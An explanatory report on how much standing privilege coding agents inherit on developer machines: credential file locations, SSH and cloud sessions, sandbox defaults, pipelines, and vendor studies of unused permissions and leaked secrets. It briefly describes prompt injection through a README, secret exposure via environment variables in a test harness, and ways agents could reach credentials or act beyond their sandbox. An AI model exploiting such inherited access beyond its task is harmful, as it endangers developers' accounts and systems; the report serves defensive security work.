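# How much standing human privilege coding agents inherit from developer environments

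## What access does a coding agent get when it starts on a developer's machine?

A coding agent is a program that gives a software task to a large language model and lets the model carry it out with tools. The model reads and edits files, runs shell commands and checks the results, repeating these steps until it judges the task finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Developers usually start an agent by typing its name in a terminal, and the operating system then treats it like any other program the developer runs. The agent can therefore use files, keys and logged-in sessions unrelated to its task.

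That excess matters because the model can misread the task and outsiders can steer it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a README file or a web page, and the model follows them. A mistake or an attack can affect anything the agent can reach.

### A failing test, step by step

When a developer asks an agent on a laptop to fix a failing unit test, the agent needs permission to read and edit one repository, run its tests, and perhaps download a package.

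A coding agent has the permissions of the developer's account before the model has read any code. On macOS and Linux, each process carries the identity of the user account that started it and passes this identity to the processes it starts. The developer's shell starts the agent, the agent starts the test runner, and all three run as the developer. When the test runner opens a file, the operating system checks the file's permissions against that account, regardless of whether a person or a model chose the command.

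The shell also passes a copy of its environment variables, which are named text values that programs use for settings, to every program in the chain unless something removes them. Many developers keep API keys there. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran it ten times in a scenario with secrets in environment variables. Without safeguards, all ten runs counted as unsafe. Goel designed the scenario to provoke unsafe behavior, so the result shows that an agent can obtain secrets through environment variables but offers little evidence of how often agents do so in ordinary jobs.

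The agent runs under the developer's account, so it can also read the credential files in the home directory. These files are often readable only by their owner, which keeps out other accounts on the machine but not the agent. Claude Code's own login, for example, is stored in an owner-only file on Linux. macOS adds a further check for some locations, but a program started from a terminal generally has whatever access the developer has already granted to the terminal.

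An agent can use a developer's credentials without reading them. When it runs `git push` or `aws s3 ls`, the tool finds a credential and authenticates with it. An agent asked to fix a broken test can therefore also push to unrelated repositories or list a company's storage buckets, even though nobody decided to give it that access.

According to *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026), a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access permissions as its user, including login credentials. Developers usually have more access than ordinary users because, as Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, they need elevated privileges to do their work and connect components directly into production systems. One participant in the interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) realised only during a coding session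 that the agent could run scripts on his machine, and was alarmed that "it can do anything it wants".

### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists least privilege as the sixth of eight design principles. Under it, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a privilege is misused. The principle applies to programs separately from users, so a laptop that gives a program all of its user's privileges violates it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) applies the principle to the case above: permission to fix a failing test should not bring with it write access to the build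 pipeline.

Operating systems allow this because they rely on ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". On Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file without naming any right to do so, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. Miller and colleagues also knew of no system based on access lists that treated individual processes as separate holders of rights, because the lists name accounts. A developer could give the agent its own account, but Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, observes that in practice everyone works under a single one. Alpert adds that there is no good way to grant access to everything on the computer except the password manager, the bank and the cloud keys.

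A program with ambient authority is easy to misuse. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, a compiler had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost. Hardy traced the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using for each request.

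A coding agent can fail in the same way as the compiler, except that the agent has only the developer's authority and takes instructions from several sources. Someone with no access to the company's cloud account can suggest a command in a README, and if the agent runs it, the command runs with the developer's access. Goel describes this attack on an agent that analyses a repository, and no step of it exploits a software flaw.

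### Where the credentials are

Most command-line tools keep their credentials in fixed places. The list below comes from StepSecurity's *Credentials*, the documentation for a product that inventories developer machines. Credential-stealing malware searches the same few places.

| Source | Default location on macOS and Linux | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| AWS credentials and config | `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.aws/config` | Amazon cloud accounts |
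| Google Cloud default credentials | `~/.config/gcloud/application_default_credentials.json` | Google cloud projects |
| SSH private keys | `~/.ssh` | Servers and Git hosts |
| Git credential store | `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.config/git/credentials` | Git hosts over HTTPS |
| netrc | `~/.netrc` | Any host listed in the file |
| GitHub CLI | `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` | GitHub |
| npm and PyPI settings | `~/.npmrc`, `~/.pypirc` | JavaScript and Python package registries |
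| Docker settings | `~/.docker/config.json` | Container image registries |
| kubeconfig | `~/.kube/config` | Kubernetes clusters |
| Terraform credentials | `~/.terraform.d/credentials.tfrc.json` | Infrastructure management |
| Vault token | `~/.vault-token` | A central store of further secrets |

This report later covers how many working keys these files hold on real machines. The access an agent gets from each source depends on how the tool behind it works.

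SSH is the usual way to log in to remote servers, and many developers also use it for Git. The private key is a file, often with a passphrase. To avoid typing the passphrase repeatedly, developers load the key into the SSH agent (a helper program unrelated to AI agents), which holds the unlocked key in memory. Other programs reach it through a socket, a local connection point whose address is in the environment variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`. A coding agent that can connect to the socket cannot copy the key out, but it can use the key to log in wherever the developer can, unless the developer has set the SSH agent to confirm each use. StepSecurity classes a key with a passphrase as "protected", which is right about copying but doesn't cover use of the key through the SSH agent.

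Git over HTTPS works similarly. When a server asks for a login, Git calls a credential helper, which fetches the token from a plain file or the system keychain. StepSecurity does not count a settings file that only points to a helper or keychain, since the secret is not in the file. This makes little difference to an agent, because `git push` succeeds either way and `git credential fill` will usually print the token. The token normally belongs to the person, so it covers every repository within its scope, not just the one the agent is working on.

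Cloud tools look for credentials in several places in a fixed order. The AWS command-line tool checks command-line options, then environment variables, then the files under `~/.aws`, and finally the container or server identity of the machine it runs on. It uses the first usable credential it finds, so a key that somebody exported in a shell profile months ago can determine which account the agent acts in. Deleting that key may only make the tool use the next source in the order. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex also uses this standard AWS credential chain when a developer runs it on Amazon Bedrock models without naming a profile.

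In Kubernetes, which many companies use to run services on clusters of machines, the kubeconfig file contains contexts that each pair a cluster with a login. One context is current, but a command can select any other in the file with a single option, including production if it is there. This is true even when the test cluster is current, which may make a developer feel safe. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) lists routine development sessions that can reach production without explicitly crossing a boundary as one of six recurring patterns of excess agent authority. The paper bases these patterns on field observations and existing guidance, and does not count how common each one is.

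Package-registry tokens can also grant more access than a task needs. Fixing a test may require downloading a package, but public packages can be downloaded without a token. The token in `~/.npmrc` may also allow publishing, which would let anyone who uses it release new versions of the developer's packages to everyone who installs them.

The table omits two other sources of access. A `.env` file holds a project's settings, often including a database password or API keys. It usually sits in the project directory, which the agent has good reason to read, and a sandbox that includes the project also includes the file. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, for example to query a database or edit tickets. It often holds a credential that the agent never sees but can use by calling the tool. Claude Code starts local MCP servers with the user's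 full access, and Anthropic states that they run outside its sandbox. A project's `.mcp.json` file does not list all of them, since Claude Code also loads servers from plugins, personal settings and account-level connectors.

The agent brings one credential of its own, the key or login for the model provider. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* calls this a particularly puzzling case, because a manipulated agent could send a third party the key it needs to run.

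### Account, credentials, sessions and network

It helps to sort all this by where the authority comes from, because a measure that removes one kind can leave the others untouched.

On its own, the user account gives an agent access only to files and processes on the machine. But the agent can affect later sessions by editing a shell startup file, which changes what runs the next time a shell starts. Anthropic blocks sandboxed commands from writing to such files because a command could otherwise grant itself permissions or install something that runs outside the sandbox.

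Stored credentials give access to systems beyond the machine. A copy works from anywhere and keeps working after the agent stops, until the credential expires or someone revokes it.

A live session is harder to copy, but it has already passed the login checks. If a developer enters a password and confirms on a phone in the morning, any program that uses the session that afternoon can do so without repeating those steps. Examples of live sessions include unlocked SSH agents, single sign-on logins to a cloud provider and logged-in browsers. Blocking access to files does little to stop a coding agent from using them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux needs an optional component to block the kind of local socket that SSH agents use.

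Network position is the easiest kind of access to overlook because it involves no secret. A laptop on the office network or a VPN can reach internal services that accept requests from anyone inside, and a database on the laptop may require no password. On a cloud server, any program that can send a web request to 169.254.169.254 may obtain temporary credentials for the server's identity. When Anthropic's Claude Code sandbox is on, it blocks host names that resolve only to the machine itself or to that metadata address, but it allows connections to allowed intranet names. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a network filter for Codex that by default also blocks private addresses, once a developer has enabled both network access and the filter.

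### Four places to run the agent

All four kinds of authority are present on the developer's machine, and the product's defaults determine how much of them the agent's commands can use. As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off by default. Even when a developer turns it on, sandboxed commands can still read the entire computer, including credential files, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block. As of June 2026, Codex has stricter defaults. It runs local commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits writing to the project and temporary directories. Developers can make particular secret files unreadable by adding rules for exact paths or patterns.

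Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults explains a weakness of blocklists. A mistake in a blocklist lets a program use something it shouldn't, and nobody notices in normal use, whereas a mistake in a list of what the program may use tends to show up at once as a refusal. Blocklists can miss credential files because the files can be moved. StepSecurity gives seven environment variables that change where they are stored, so a rule for the default path can protect a file that is no longer there. Filters on environment variables can also miss credentials. OpenAI's configuration guide describes an automatic filter in Codex for names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, but a variable named `DATABASE_URL` with a password inside it would pass.

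A container or remote workspace reduces the access an agent inherits by replacing the developer's home directory with a fresh one. A container also encloses the whole agent, including its file tools and MCP servers. Depending on the set-up, however, convenience features in development tools can restore some of the developer's access. Visual Studio Code's extension for development containers, for example, forwards a running SSH agent into the container and reuses the developer's local Git login. Anthropic tells operators to review which directories are writable from inside, which credentials and tokens are reachable, and what the agent can reach over the network. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the Codex credentials.

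Vendor-hosted agents start with an empty machine and a connection to the code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how Claude Code's cloud sessions keep the developer's GitHub credential on Anthropic's servers. The virtual machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session, and a proxy outside it checks each Git request and attaches the real credential. Nothing is carried over from the laptop. The developer's authority still limits what the agent can do. The proxy blocks branch deletion and tag pushes, but which branches the session may update depends on how GitHub's rules apply to the access the developer connected. If that access can bypass a rule, the rule does not stop the agent. In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI makes other secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. The agent stays offline unless the developer decides otherwise.

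Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets a developer steer a session from a web page, but the agent still runs on the local machine, with the access that entails. Anthropic notes that no cloud machine or sandbox is involved.

In a build pipeline, the automated process that tests and deploys code after each change, the agent has no human account to inherit, so it gets the job's identity. On GitHub's service, it gets a token that expires when the job ends, plus any secrets the workflow file passes in. For a deployment job, these secrets may be production credentials. A team can limit what the agent can do. For example, OpenAI documents a Codex setting for pipelines in which the agent can only read files and never asks for approval.

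Pipelines also matter for agents that run elsewhere. Goel calls them privilege amplifiers because an agent in a tight sandbox may still be able to trigger or write a workflow that runs with deployment rights the agent lacks. Saltzer and Schroeder described the general difficulty. To find out whether a user, O'Hara, can access a file, they wrote, one must check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. For the agent with the failing test, effective authority, meaning everything it can reach directly or indirectly, includes whatever a pushed commit sets in motion.

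### Standing and just-in-time access

The placements also differ in how long access lasts. Nearly all access on the laptop is standing privilege, which exists before the task and remains afterwards. The session credential in a hosted machine is closer to just-in-time access, which someone grants for a task and withdraws when the task ends or the time limit expires.

Revoking access is the hard part. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that if an owner revokes access while a program is using a file, letting the program finish may be unacceptable, but stopping it immediately may seriously harm the work. With coding agents, the problem arises within a single session. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses its title term for a temporary permission that remains available after the step that justified it has ended. An agent might need network access to install one dependency, then keep that access for the remaining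 hour while it reads files that nobody has vetted. The paper proposes Portico, a program between the model and its tools that ties each permission to one episode of work and revokes it when the episode ends.

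## How much of the access that people hold do they use?

The excess access an agent inherits from a developer depends on how much access organisations grant and how much of it people use. Several companies that sell access tools have published figures on both, mostly from their own customers.

### The Oso and Cyera study

The most direct evidence about people comes from Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). Oso sells software that controls what users and agents can do inside applications, and its partner in the study, Cyera, sells data security. The two companies compared the permissions of 2.4 million workers with what those workers did in business applications over 90 days. The workers held 3.6 billion permissions, about 1,500 each, and used 4% of them. Those who took any action used 17% of theirs. Workers also opened 9% of the sensitive records they could access.

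The 4% covers everyone with an account, including the many people who never log in. It is separate from Oso's finding that only 4 in 100 workers take any action in most applications. The 17% leaves out idle accounts and, as Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains, describes how much of their access people use once they have logged in. The 4% is the better measure of how much of the access a company has handed out lies idle, while the 17% is better for judging whether active users' permissions fit their work.

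If 4% of workers were active and each used 17% of an equal share of the permissions, overall use would be 0.7%, not 4%. For overall use to be 4%, the active workers would have to hold about 24% of all permissions. That is possible if nearly everyone uses a few large applications and hardly anyone uses the rest.

The 17% figure is probably the closer guide to what a coding agent inherits, because the applications a developer uses every day are the ones with a working key or session on the laptop. The agent inherits access to an idle account only if something on the machine, such as a single sign-on session, still opens it.

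### What to count, and for how long

Oso counts one kind of action on one type of resource as one permission. A worker who is allowed to read documents and opens just one in 90 days counts as having fully used that permission, even if it covers a thousand documents. Oso's example is a hypothetical sales operations manager who has eight kinds of permission in a system with 500 sales opportunities. Over 90 days she views 15 opportunities and edits 3. The first two rows below use Oso's two measures, and the third counts each operation on each opportunity separately.

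| What is counted | Held | Used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of permission | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Opportunities opened | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| Viewing, editing and deleting, for each opportunity | 1,500 | 18 | 1.2% |

The third row is closest to an agent's effective authority. An agent with a token for 200 repositories can damage all 200, but under Oso's method one push to one of them would count as full use of the write permission, so the 17% understates the excess in this respect.

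Oso's definition of the record measure also counts all users together, so the study's 9% probably overstates how much of the reachable data any one person opens. In another of Oso's invented examples, 150 members of a customer team together open 4,000 of 50,000 customer records, or 8%. If no two members opened the same record, the average member opened 27, or about 0.05%.

The share of permissions that people use also depends on the observation period. If their permissions stay the same, a longer period can raise the share but not lower it. A permission needed for one annual job, such as renewing a certificate, will show no use in about three out of four 90-day periods. An agent's task may last only twenty minutes, and hardly anyone uses 17% of their permissions in that time.

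Oso acknowledges that the companies in its sample already invest in tools to manage access and data risk. In Oso's press release, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), chief executive Graham Neray says the gap at the average enterprise is "almost certainly worse". He may be right, but the study has no data on other companies, and its sample could instead overstate the gap. Some companies buy such tools because their permissions are poorly managed, and software that divides permissions finely gives each user more of them to leave unused.

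Neray, Oso's chief executive, expected users to have far more access than they use. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, he recalls promising to shave his head if they didn't. This is a reason to treat 4% as a rough figure for some companies' applications, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong, and a large gap would remain even if they contained quite a lot of error. Oso also predicts that agents will exercise the dormant permissions, which can't be tested with data on human workers.

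### Cloud accounts and GitHub workflows

The same post states that in fifty years nobody had measured least privilege. Microsoft had published two sets of figures by then, though for cloud infrastructure rather than business applications. The *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) drew on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of the permissions granted to them. An identity here is any account that can act in the cloud, whether it belongs to a person or a program. The *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) drew on more than 500 assessments and found that 1% of granted permissions were used.

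Microsoft presents this as a widening gap, but the first headline figure is the proportion of identities below a threshold, while the second is the share of permissions used. The 1% figure is also a poor estimate of how much of their access people use, because programs outnumbered people ten to one in the 2023 data and more than 80% of the programs' identities were inactive.

The percentage of permissions used depends heavily on how many a person holds. The main cloud platforms offered over 40,000 permissions, and more than half of all identities were "super admins" with access to every permission and resource. Someone who held all 40,000 and used 400 different ones would score only 1%, even though 400 different operations is a lot of work. Cloud providers also keep adding services with new permissions, so an administrator who does the same job every year will score lower every year.

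Microsoft used both reports to promote a product that finds and removes unused permissions, and the 2023 report ends by inviting readers to request their own risk assessment. Organisations that agree to an assessment may not be typical.

Veza, which also sells access tools, has newer figures, but they count the permissions identities hold rather than the ones they use. In December 2025 it reported that the average identity held 96,000 entitlements and that 38% of accounts were dormant. The Oso study found 1,500 permissions per worker, so Veza's average is 64 times higher. The gap probably comes more from what each company counts than from how much access people have. Veza's average may also be far higher than what a typical identity holds, because 0.01% of machine identities controlled 80% of all cloud permissions in its data.

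One widely quoted figure does concern developers' tools: 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had too much access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites it next to Microsoft's 1% as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege. A workflow is the file that defines a build pipeline on GitHub, and the figure refers to the access held by the pipeline's temporary token.

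The original study, *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022), covered 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. The workflows' access token could write to the repository by default, unless developers restricted it by adding a `permissions` field to the workflow file. About 900 workflows, or 0.2%, had the field. The researchers classed the remaining 99.8% as over-privileged.

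The 99.8% is therefore the share of workflows that kept a default setting. The researchers did not check which of them needed write access, and some surely did. They found repositories by searching for activity by GitHub's automation account. This left out repositories whose workflows neither updated the repository nor used GitHub's programming interfaces, and those workflows had the least need for write access.

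The field was also new. GitHub (2021) had announced it that April, along with a setting that let administrators make read-only access the default across a repository or organisation. A repository protected by that setting would still have counted as over-privileged, because the setting does not appear in the workflow file.

From February 2023, GitHub made the workflow token read-only by default for new enterprises and for new organisations outside any enterprise (GitHub, 2023). New organisations inside an enterprise inherit its setting, and existing customers kept their existing settings. After the change, GitHub noted that a significant number of workflows still had a token with full write access because of their default settings. It released a tool that monitors workflows and recommends the minimum permissions for each. A coding agent in a build pipeline may therefore get a writable token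 at a company that joined GitHub in 2019 and a read-only one at a company that joined in 2024, even if nobody at either company chose the setting.

None of these sources gives a separate figure for human developers, who could use a larger or smaller share of their permissions than other staff do. Their elevated access gives them more permissions that could go unused, but they probably also use a wider range of operations than a salesperson does.

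### Why access accumulates

Field studies of access management are older and much smaller than the vendors' datasets, but they help explain the gap. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed thirteen administrators at two universities and three non-profit organisations for *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009). Most managed doors and keys, and a few managed file systems. The people who decided who should have access usually did not change the settings themselves, and information did not always pass between the two groups. Six administrators described departures or other staff changes that nobody had told them about.

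Access is easier to remove when people leave an organisation than when they change jobs within it. At one of the universities, the card system was linked to the registrar's records and automatically removed people's access when they left. Someone who changes jobs remains in the organisation's records and may need some of their old access for a while, so there is no obvious moment to remove it.

Such changes can be frequent. *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (Schneier, 2009) mentions a business group of 3,000 people that made 1,000 role changes in three months. They can also be costly. Bauer and colleagues describe a Société Générale employee who moved from monitoring trades to making them and kept his old access rights. Those rights, along with knowledge from his earlier job, helped him trade far beyond the bank's limits, and in 2008 the bank reported a loss of $7.2 billion.

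Urgent requests also add to the access people hold. For *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* (2008), one contact in financial services told Sinclair and Smith that the need to grant access quickly had led to shared passwords and "spaghetti" access controls, and that nobody knew any longer who had access to what, or why. Administrators in the Bauer study disliked exceptions for a related reason, and one said it was hard even to remember that an exception existed. If a developer gets access to a production database during an outage at night, people can forget about that access in the same way, because by morning everyone has moved on to the cause of the outage.

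Because permissions are bundled, a person who needs one often receives dozens. Schneier compares this to giving someone a whole file cabinet because picking out the right files is too much trouble. Salesforce, a customer database, recommends small basic profiles with separate permission sets for particular roles, but in the companies Cyera examined, more than 80% of access came through fixed profiles. When an administrator adds a permission to a profile for one new task, everyone with that profile gets it. Most of these companies gave administrator rights to around 5% of users, but several gave them to nearly 30%.

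Copying a colleague's access has a similar effect. A manager who does not know which permissions a job requires can ask for the newcomer to have the same access as someone already doing it. The newcomer then also receives any permissions the colleague kept from earlier jobs and old emergencies.

Excess access matters more because it is rarely noticed. People complain within minutes when they have too little access, but they have no reason to report having too much. One administrator in the Bauer study heard about possible excess a few times a year, when somebody saw a person in a room and emailed to ask whether that person was allowed in. Nobody can see an unused cloud permission that way, which is part of the case for periodic access reviews.

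Bauer and colleagues' interviews cannot show how much each cause contributes, and they included nobody at a for-profit company. Sinclair (2013) partly fills the second gap in *Access Control In and For the Real World*, which reports two studies of 52 participants at four companies in finance, software and health care, and calls current practice "dysfunctional at best".

### Is unused access unneeded?

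Cyera concludes that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing". Oso also assumes that unused access is unneeded. It says that workers have ten times the access they need, but its only evidence is that they opened 9% of the records they could reach.

Emergency access is the clearest counterexample. Sinclair and Smith describe a power-grid control room where anyone present can do anything, because logging in or getting authorisation would take too long in an emergency. Several medical institutions let every clinician see every patient's data, because too strict a rule could lead to deaths. An oil refinery's control room had a password, but it was written on the door so that anyone could get in and turn things off during a fire. A 90-day log would show nearly all of this access as unused.

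People also need access to cover for one another. During an interview with Bauer and colleagues, one administrator took a call about an employee who was covering for someone in another department and could not log in to the absent colleague's computer. Software teams that take turns on call need this kind of access too. If ten developers can reach production and only one has to during a quiet quarter, the log shows nine unused permissions, but the team may need any of them next month.

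Whether to keep a rarely used permission depends on how the chance that someone will need it, times the harm from not having it, compares with the chance of misuse times the damage. Usage logs help estimate only the chance of need, and they are least reliable for rare events. Asking people may not help much either, because, as Schneier notes, it is often unclear what information an employee needs until the need arises.

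Cutting access too far can also make security worse. Sinclair and Smith heard of staff who moved data into unapproved tools because the approved ones got in their way. They also heard of a chief information security officer who spent the first part of each day working around policies set by the officer's own group. When people borrow a password to get past a restriction, they gain access that a count of permissions won't show.

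Still, people who need access don't always need standing privilege. Sinclair and Smith describe "break-glass" access, which a user can take immediately by acknowledging that the step is significant and that someone will audit it. Even this would be too slow for the power-grid control room, but a delay of a minute is probably acceptable for most software outages.

Some unused access is also clearly unnecessary, such as permissions left over from a previous job. Veza counted 824,000 accounts, 8% of its total, that had working entitlements but no owner in the company's staff records. Cyera's advice is sound for many of these, although a few may run something important. The 96% is best read as an upper limit on what companies could remove. The true figure is lower, but nobody has measured by how much.

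The objection justifies the developer's access more than the agent's. A developer on call may need the production database to deal with an outage, but an agent does not need it to fix that developer's unit test. The agent would need it only if the developer had asked it to deal with the outage.

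## How many old credentials are within an agent's reach?

An agent can exercise a developer's unused permissions only if it can reach a credential that still works. A key that a developer created for a project in 2022 and then forgot may still give access to everything the project used. Counts of such credentials come from cloud accounts, public code and developers' machines, and each count covers only part of what an agent could find.

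### Cloud keys are getting older

Datadog sells cloud monitoring software and publishes yearly figures on the organisations that use it. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 30% of AWS IAM users had an access key more than three years old in 2026, up from 20% in 2023. An IAM user is an account inside AWS with its own password or keys, and can belong to a person or a program. For Google Cloud service accounts, which belong to programs, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. Among applications registered in Microsoft's Entra ID, it peaked at about 17% in 2024 and fell to about 13% in 2026.

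These percentages leave out identities with no active key, so the share with old keys can rise while the number stays the same. Suppose 100 users at a company have active keys, and 20 of those users have old ones. If the company replaces the keys of 40 other users with single sign-on, the share with old keys rises from 20% to 33% (20 of 60).

Some of the rise may have come about this way, because companies are moving people to single sign-on. In 2026, 63% of organisations in Datadog's data used only single sign-on to log in to the AWS web console, up from 55% in 2024. But Datadog measured this from console logins, and an access key works from the command line without one, so a company among the 63% can still have old keys in its developers' home directories.

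Companies also keep making new keys. Datadog measures the age of each IAM user's oldest key. In the 2026 data, that key was less than a year old for 43% of users with a key and older for the other 57%. The older share was 60% in Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) and 59% in Datadog (2025). It has therefore changed little while the share over three years old has grown, which suggests that many keys kept past their first year stay for several more.

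In the 2024 data, over half of the IAM users with a key more than a year old had credentials that nobody had used for 90 days. That comes to at least 30% of all IAM users with keys. Datadog suggested that such credentials "could trivially be removed". This is probably true of most, but a key needed for an annual job could also go unused for 90 days.

AI services are adding more long-lived keys. Nearly half of the organisations that use Gemini through Google Cloud have long-lived Gemini keys. Azure creates such keys by default with each AI resource, and 97% of organisations have not changed that default.

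Datadog's figures cannot show where copies of a key are stored, because a cloud provider knows that the key exists and when somebody last used it, but not whether it is on a laptop, a build server or both.

### Leaked secrets that still work

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, retested secrets that it had found in public GitHub commits and confirmed as valid in 2022. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that 64% of them still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Owners therefore disabled only about one in twelve of the remaining valid secrets during 2025.

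The 64% comes from secrets in public repositories, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the keys on a laptop. Owners of public secrets had more reason to act than the owner of a key in a private file, and GitGuardian automatically emails people whose public commits contain secrets. That suggests private keys may stay valid even longer. On the other hand, public repositories include many hobby projects and abandoned accounts, whose owners may never look at a warning.

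An independent study, *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), found similar neglect on websites. It searched about 10 million web pages and identified 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, which had been exposed for 12 months on average. Within two weeks of the researchers notifying the owners, the number of credentials visible on the pages had halved, but the number that worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After nearly six months, 660 still worked, partly because some of the warnings never arrived, but also because many owners had evidently deleted the key from the page without deactivating it.

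Most coding agents at companies work on private code, so secrets there matter more than those in public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Deleting a secret from the current version of a file doesn't remove it from the repository's history, which an agent can read with an ordinary Git command.

### What malware found on 6,943 machines

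The largest public count of credentials on machines comes from a theft in November 2025, when malware known as Shai-Hulud 2 spread through infected JavaScript packages. When someone installed one, the malware copied the machine's environment variables, usually searched its files for secrets, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories.

GitGuardian analysed what the malware had published and found 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets across 6,943 systems. That is an average of about 42 occurrences and fewer than 5 unique secrets per system.

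The lower figure understates how many different secrets a machine held on average, because GitGuardian counted each unique secret only once across the whole dataset. A deployment key on 100 build servers adds at least 100 to the occurrences but only one to the unique total. The true average must be between 5 and 42 different secrets per machine.

The average is a poor guide to any particular developer's machine, because most machines were well below it and a few were far above it. In the chart on GitGuardian's web page for its 2026 report, 3,869 machines (56%) had up to 10 secrets and 405 (6%) had 100 or more. Those 405 machines held at least 40,500 secrets in total, more than the 3,869 machines in the lowest group could have held. (The full report gives the share with more than 10 secrets as about 30%, but the chart's bars for those machines add up to 44%.)

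The averages cover a mix of systems, of which developers' machines were a minority. GitGuardian classed 59% of the systems as build runners, the machines that run the jobs in a build pipeline. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), a study of the same attack by the cloud security company Wiz, attributes only 23% of infections to developer machines. Wiz worked from about 24,000 files describing infected systems, only half of them unique, so its figure may give more weight to pipelines that ran repeatedly.

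The totals also depend on what counts as a secret. The malware's scanner reported 339,000 unique secrets, ten times as many as GitGuardian accepted. Many of the rest were false alarms from a software library that came with the malware. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that vendors' counts are not a census, and that detecting a secret does not establish that it was live.

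In this case GitGuardian tested the unique secrets and found that 3,760 of them, or 11%, still worked. The number was probably higher on the day of the theft, because many owners seem to have revoked their keys before the test. The malware also missed some secrets, since its search of local files ran in only about two-thirds of cases and its component for collecting cloud credentials almost always returned an empty file.

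### 150 secrets per laptop

GitGuardian reported a much higher figure in June 2026, when it announced Developer Endpoint Protection, a product that searches developers' machines for credentials. The company said that developer laptops in its early-access programme held an average of 150 secrets each, and that some held thousands.

| | Shai-Hulud 2 data | Laptop scans |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 6,943 systems, 59% of them build runners | Laptops of early-access customers |
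| Places searched | Environment variables, and local files in about two-thirds of cases | Files across the machine, including shell histories, caches and AI tools' logs |
| Average per machine | 42 occurrences, or 5 unique secrets if each counts once across all machines | 150 secrets |
| Confirmed as working | 3,760 in total | No figure published |

The two results are compatible. A build runner often starts from a clean image and receives only the secrets for its job, whereas a laptop may collect them for years. GitGuardian's product also looked in more places than the malware did. Around 40% of the high-risk and critical secrets it found were in AI tools' directories and log files, which the malware did not search. (In CyberNewswire's *Developer laptops are the credential store attackers are picking through in 2026* (2026), GitGuardian's chief executive applies the 40% to all secrets, but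 the product announcement has the narrower wording.)

A few machines with thousands of secrets can also raise the average a lot. If one laptop in twenty held 2,000 secrets and the average was 150, the other nineteen would average only about 53. The median would better describe a typical laptop, but GitGuardian hasn't published it.

The customers in the sample may not be typical, as with the vendors' permission studies. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* cautions against treating the numbers as a universal estimate. It reports that 38% of the unique secrets were private keys and another 22% were credentials for cloud accounts, identity providers and secret managers. So most of the 150 are not passwords for test databases, though some of the private keys may no longer give access to anything.

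The laptop scans are a better guide than the stolen data to what a coding agent can reach, because an agent running outside a sandbox can read most of the same files. Dozens of secrets on a developer's laptop would probably not be unusual, but it is unknown how many of them still work.

### Why old keys stay in place

According to GitGuardian, developers often create a "temporary" credential to get something working and save it in a local file, which feels safe because it is on their own machine. Replacing the credential later, called rotation, can take much longer than the minute it took to create.

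*Signed RL Environments* (2026), which builds training exercises for AI agents, includes one that shows how revoking an old key can break running services. A billing service's key has leaked, and the agent must create a new key, move every program that uses the old one onto it, check each program, and only then revoke the old key. The written instructions date from when only one service used the key, so anyone who followed only those instructions would cut off the services that have started using it since. Part of the agent's reward depends on never revoking a key that a running program still holds.

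People face the same difficulty with less information. According to GitGuardian, teams copy credentials into build systems, repositories and container images, and share them with other teams and vendors. In 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside companies in 2025, the secret appeared only in tools such as Slack or Jira, where people often paste keys during urgent troubleshooting. A developer who finds one of these keys on a laptop two years later may not know who created it or what else depends on it. The creator may have left, and perhaps nobody else feels entitled to switch it off.

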